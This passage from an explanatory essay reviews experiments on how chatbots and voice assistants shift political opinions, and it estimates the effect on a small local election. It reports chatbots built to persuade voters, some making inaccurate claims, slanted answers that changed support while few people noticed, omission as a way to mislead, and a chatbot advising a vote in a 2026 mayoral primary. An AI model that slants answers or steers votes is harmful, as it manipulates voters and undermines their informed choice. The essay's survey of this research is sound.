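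These results don't contradict those of Shu and colleagues. A reader can learn true facts from a summary and still lean a little further left or right because of how the summary presents them.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Readers' opinions shift more when a chatbot has instructions to persuade. In late summer 2024, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), each conversation had three rounds of messages, and the model had to stay respectful and factual while adapting its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

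*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier tests. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives different figures, in which the Harris voters moved further. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections, chatbots moved a candidate's opponents by about 10 points.

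Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained a month later. If that share applied to likely Trump voters, the 3.9-point effect among them would have shrunk to about 1.3 points. Science News adds that the conversations seldom changed how participants planned to vote, but mostly made them feel somewhat warmer towards a candidate they opposed.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts. They were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than the candidate's personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand told Waldron that even accurate claims can "mislead by omission". An answer that lists X's ring road, pool and library similarly makes a factual case for him, even if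 nobody instructed the chatbot to support him.

One difference between these chats and a question about X is that participants talked with the chatbot, whereas a resident may read a single answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study of political issues with nearly 77,000 participants, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than a written message by the same model. The message alone must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points, although it was written to persuade. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained after a month.

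The other difference is that participants in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. A resident who asks a chatbot about a local figure gets no such warning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests that this matters because, as its title indicates, people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. In its experiment with 2,144 Americans, researchers told some participants before a chat about economic policy that the model favoured the party they opposed.

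### Candidates nobody has heard of

Rand told 404 Media (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*) that the effects were weaker in the United States because Harris and Trump were very well known, and new evidence has less effect on people who have already heard a lot of it. The experiments differed in many other ways, but tests on policies fit this explanation. When the same team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), slanted AI search answers strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, an electoral system that many Americans don't know well, but had less effect on people who already knew about it.

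The largest effects for unfamiliar candidates come from a simulated voice assistant rather than a language model. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) recruited Americans who knew almost nothing about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main rivals in Australia's 2019 election. Participants read a short neutral biography of each man, then asked the assistant questions and heard answers that favoured one of them. One slanted answer increased the number who would vote for the favoured candidate by 43.8 percent, and six increased it by 65.8 percent. In an evenly split group of 100, one answer would raise the favoured candidate's support from 50 to about 72. Only 4.9 percent of participants reported bias after one answer, compared with 40.7 percent after six.

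In a later study, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) found an increase of 72.1 percent after one round of two slanted answers about the same Australians, and 98.6 percent after three rounds. With Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, whom participants knew well, slanted search results produced increases of only 14.3 to 22.6 percent. Fame may not account for the whole gap, because the first test used spoken answers and the second used a page of search results.

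These figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect a chatbot would have in a real race. The answers were much cruder than a typical chatbot reply. In one version, Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and the other version swapped the names. The participants were also Americans, who had no stake in an Australian election and no information beyond the biographies, though a voter who knows nothing about two council candidates is in a somewhat similar position.

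### Chatbots built to inform voters

Chatbots with good sources can inform voters without noticeably pushing them towards one side. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) gave some Californian voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others a traditional digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on how they voted. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* found that a voting-advice chatbot taught young adults where the parties stood but had less effect on which party they preferred.

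A chatbot can also change votes in a way that most people would welcome. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which a guide based on Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data brought people's choices closer to their own policy views. All three tools relied on sources or party positions that someone had already collected, which are missing for many local figures.

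### From survey answers to votes

None of these experiments shows that a chatbot has changed the result of an election. Participants read or chatted because researchers paid or asked them to, and most answered the final questions within minutes. Outside the experiments, voters choose whether to ask a chatbot. They also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, any of which may cancel out the effect of a slanted answer.

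As a rough calculation, suppose 2,000 people vote in a council election and 8 percent of them, the share of American adults who used chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, ask a chatbot about the candidates. If the answers all favour one candidate and get one in 20 of these voters to switch to that candidate, eight votes move and the margin changes by 16. That would decide only a very close race. The true share may be lower than one in 20, since the conversations about Harris and Trump seldom changed anyone's vote, or higher if the voters have never heard of the candidates.

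Voters ask chatbots about local races. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a case in which Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over council member Nithya Raman in the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles. But both women were well known in the city, and voters could easily find other coverage of them.

No published experiment seems to have tested how accounts of local figures affect readers' opinions, even though readers have the fewest other sources about them. Researchers could give residents of several towns accurate accounts of a former mayor, some of which omit his conviction, then ask for their opinions immediately and a month later. They should let participants look for other sources, and record how many do and what they find. They would also have to tell everyone the full story at the end.

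X left office in 1983, so no election is at stake. In that experiment, researchers could usefully ask residents whether they want to keep his name on the street.
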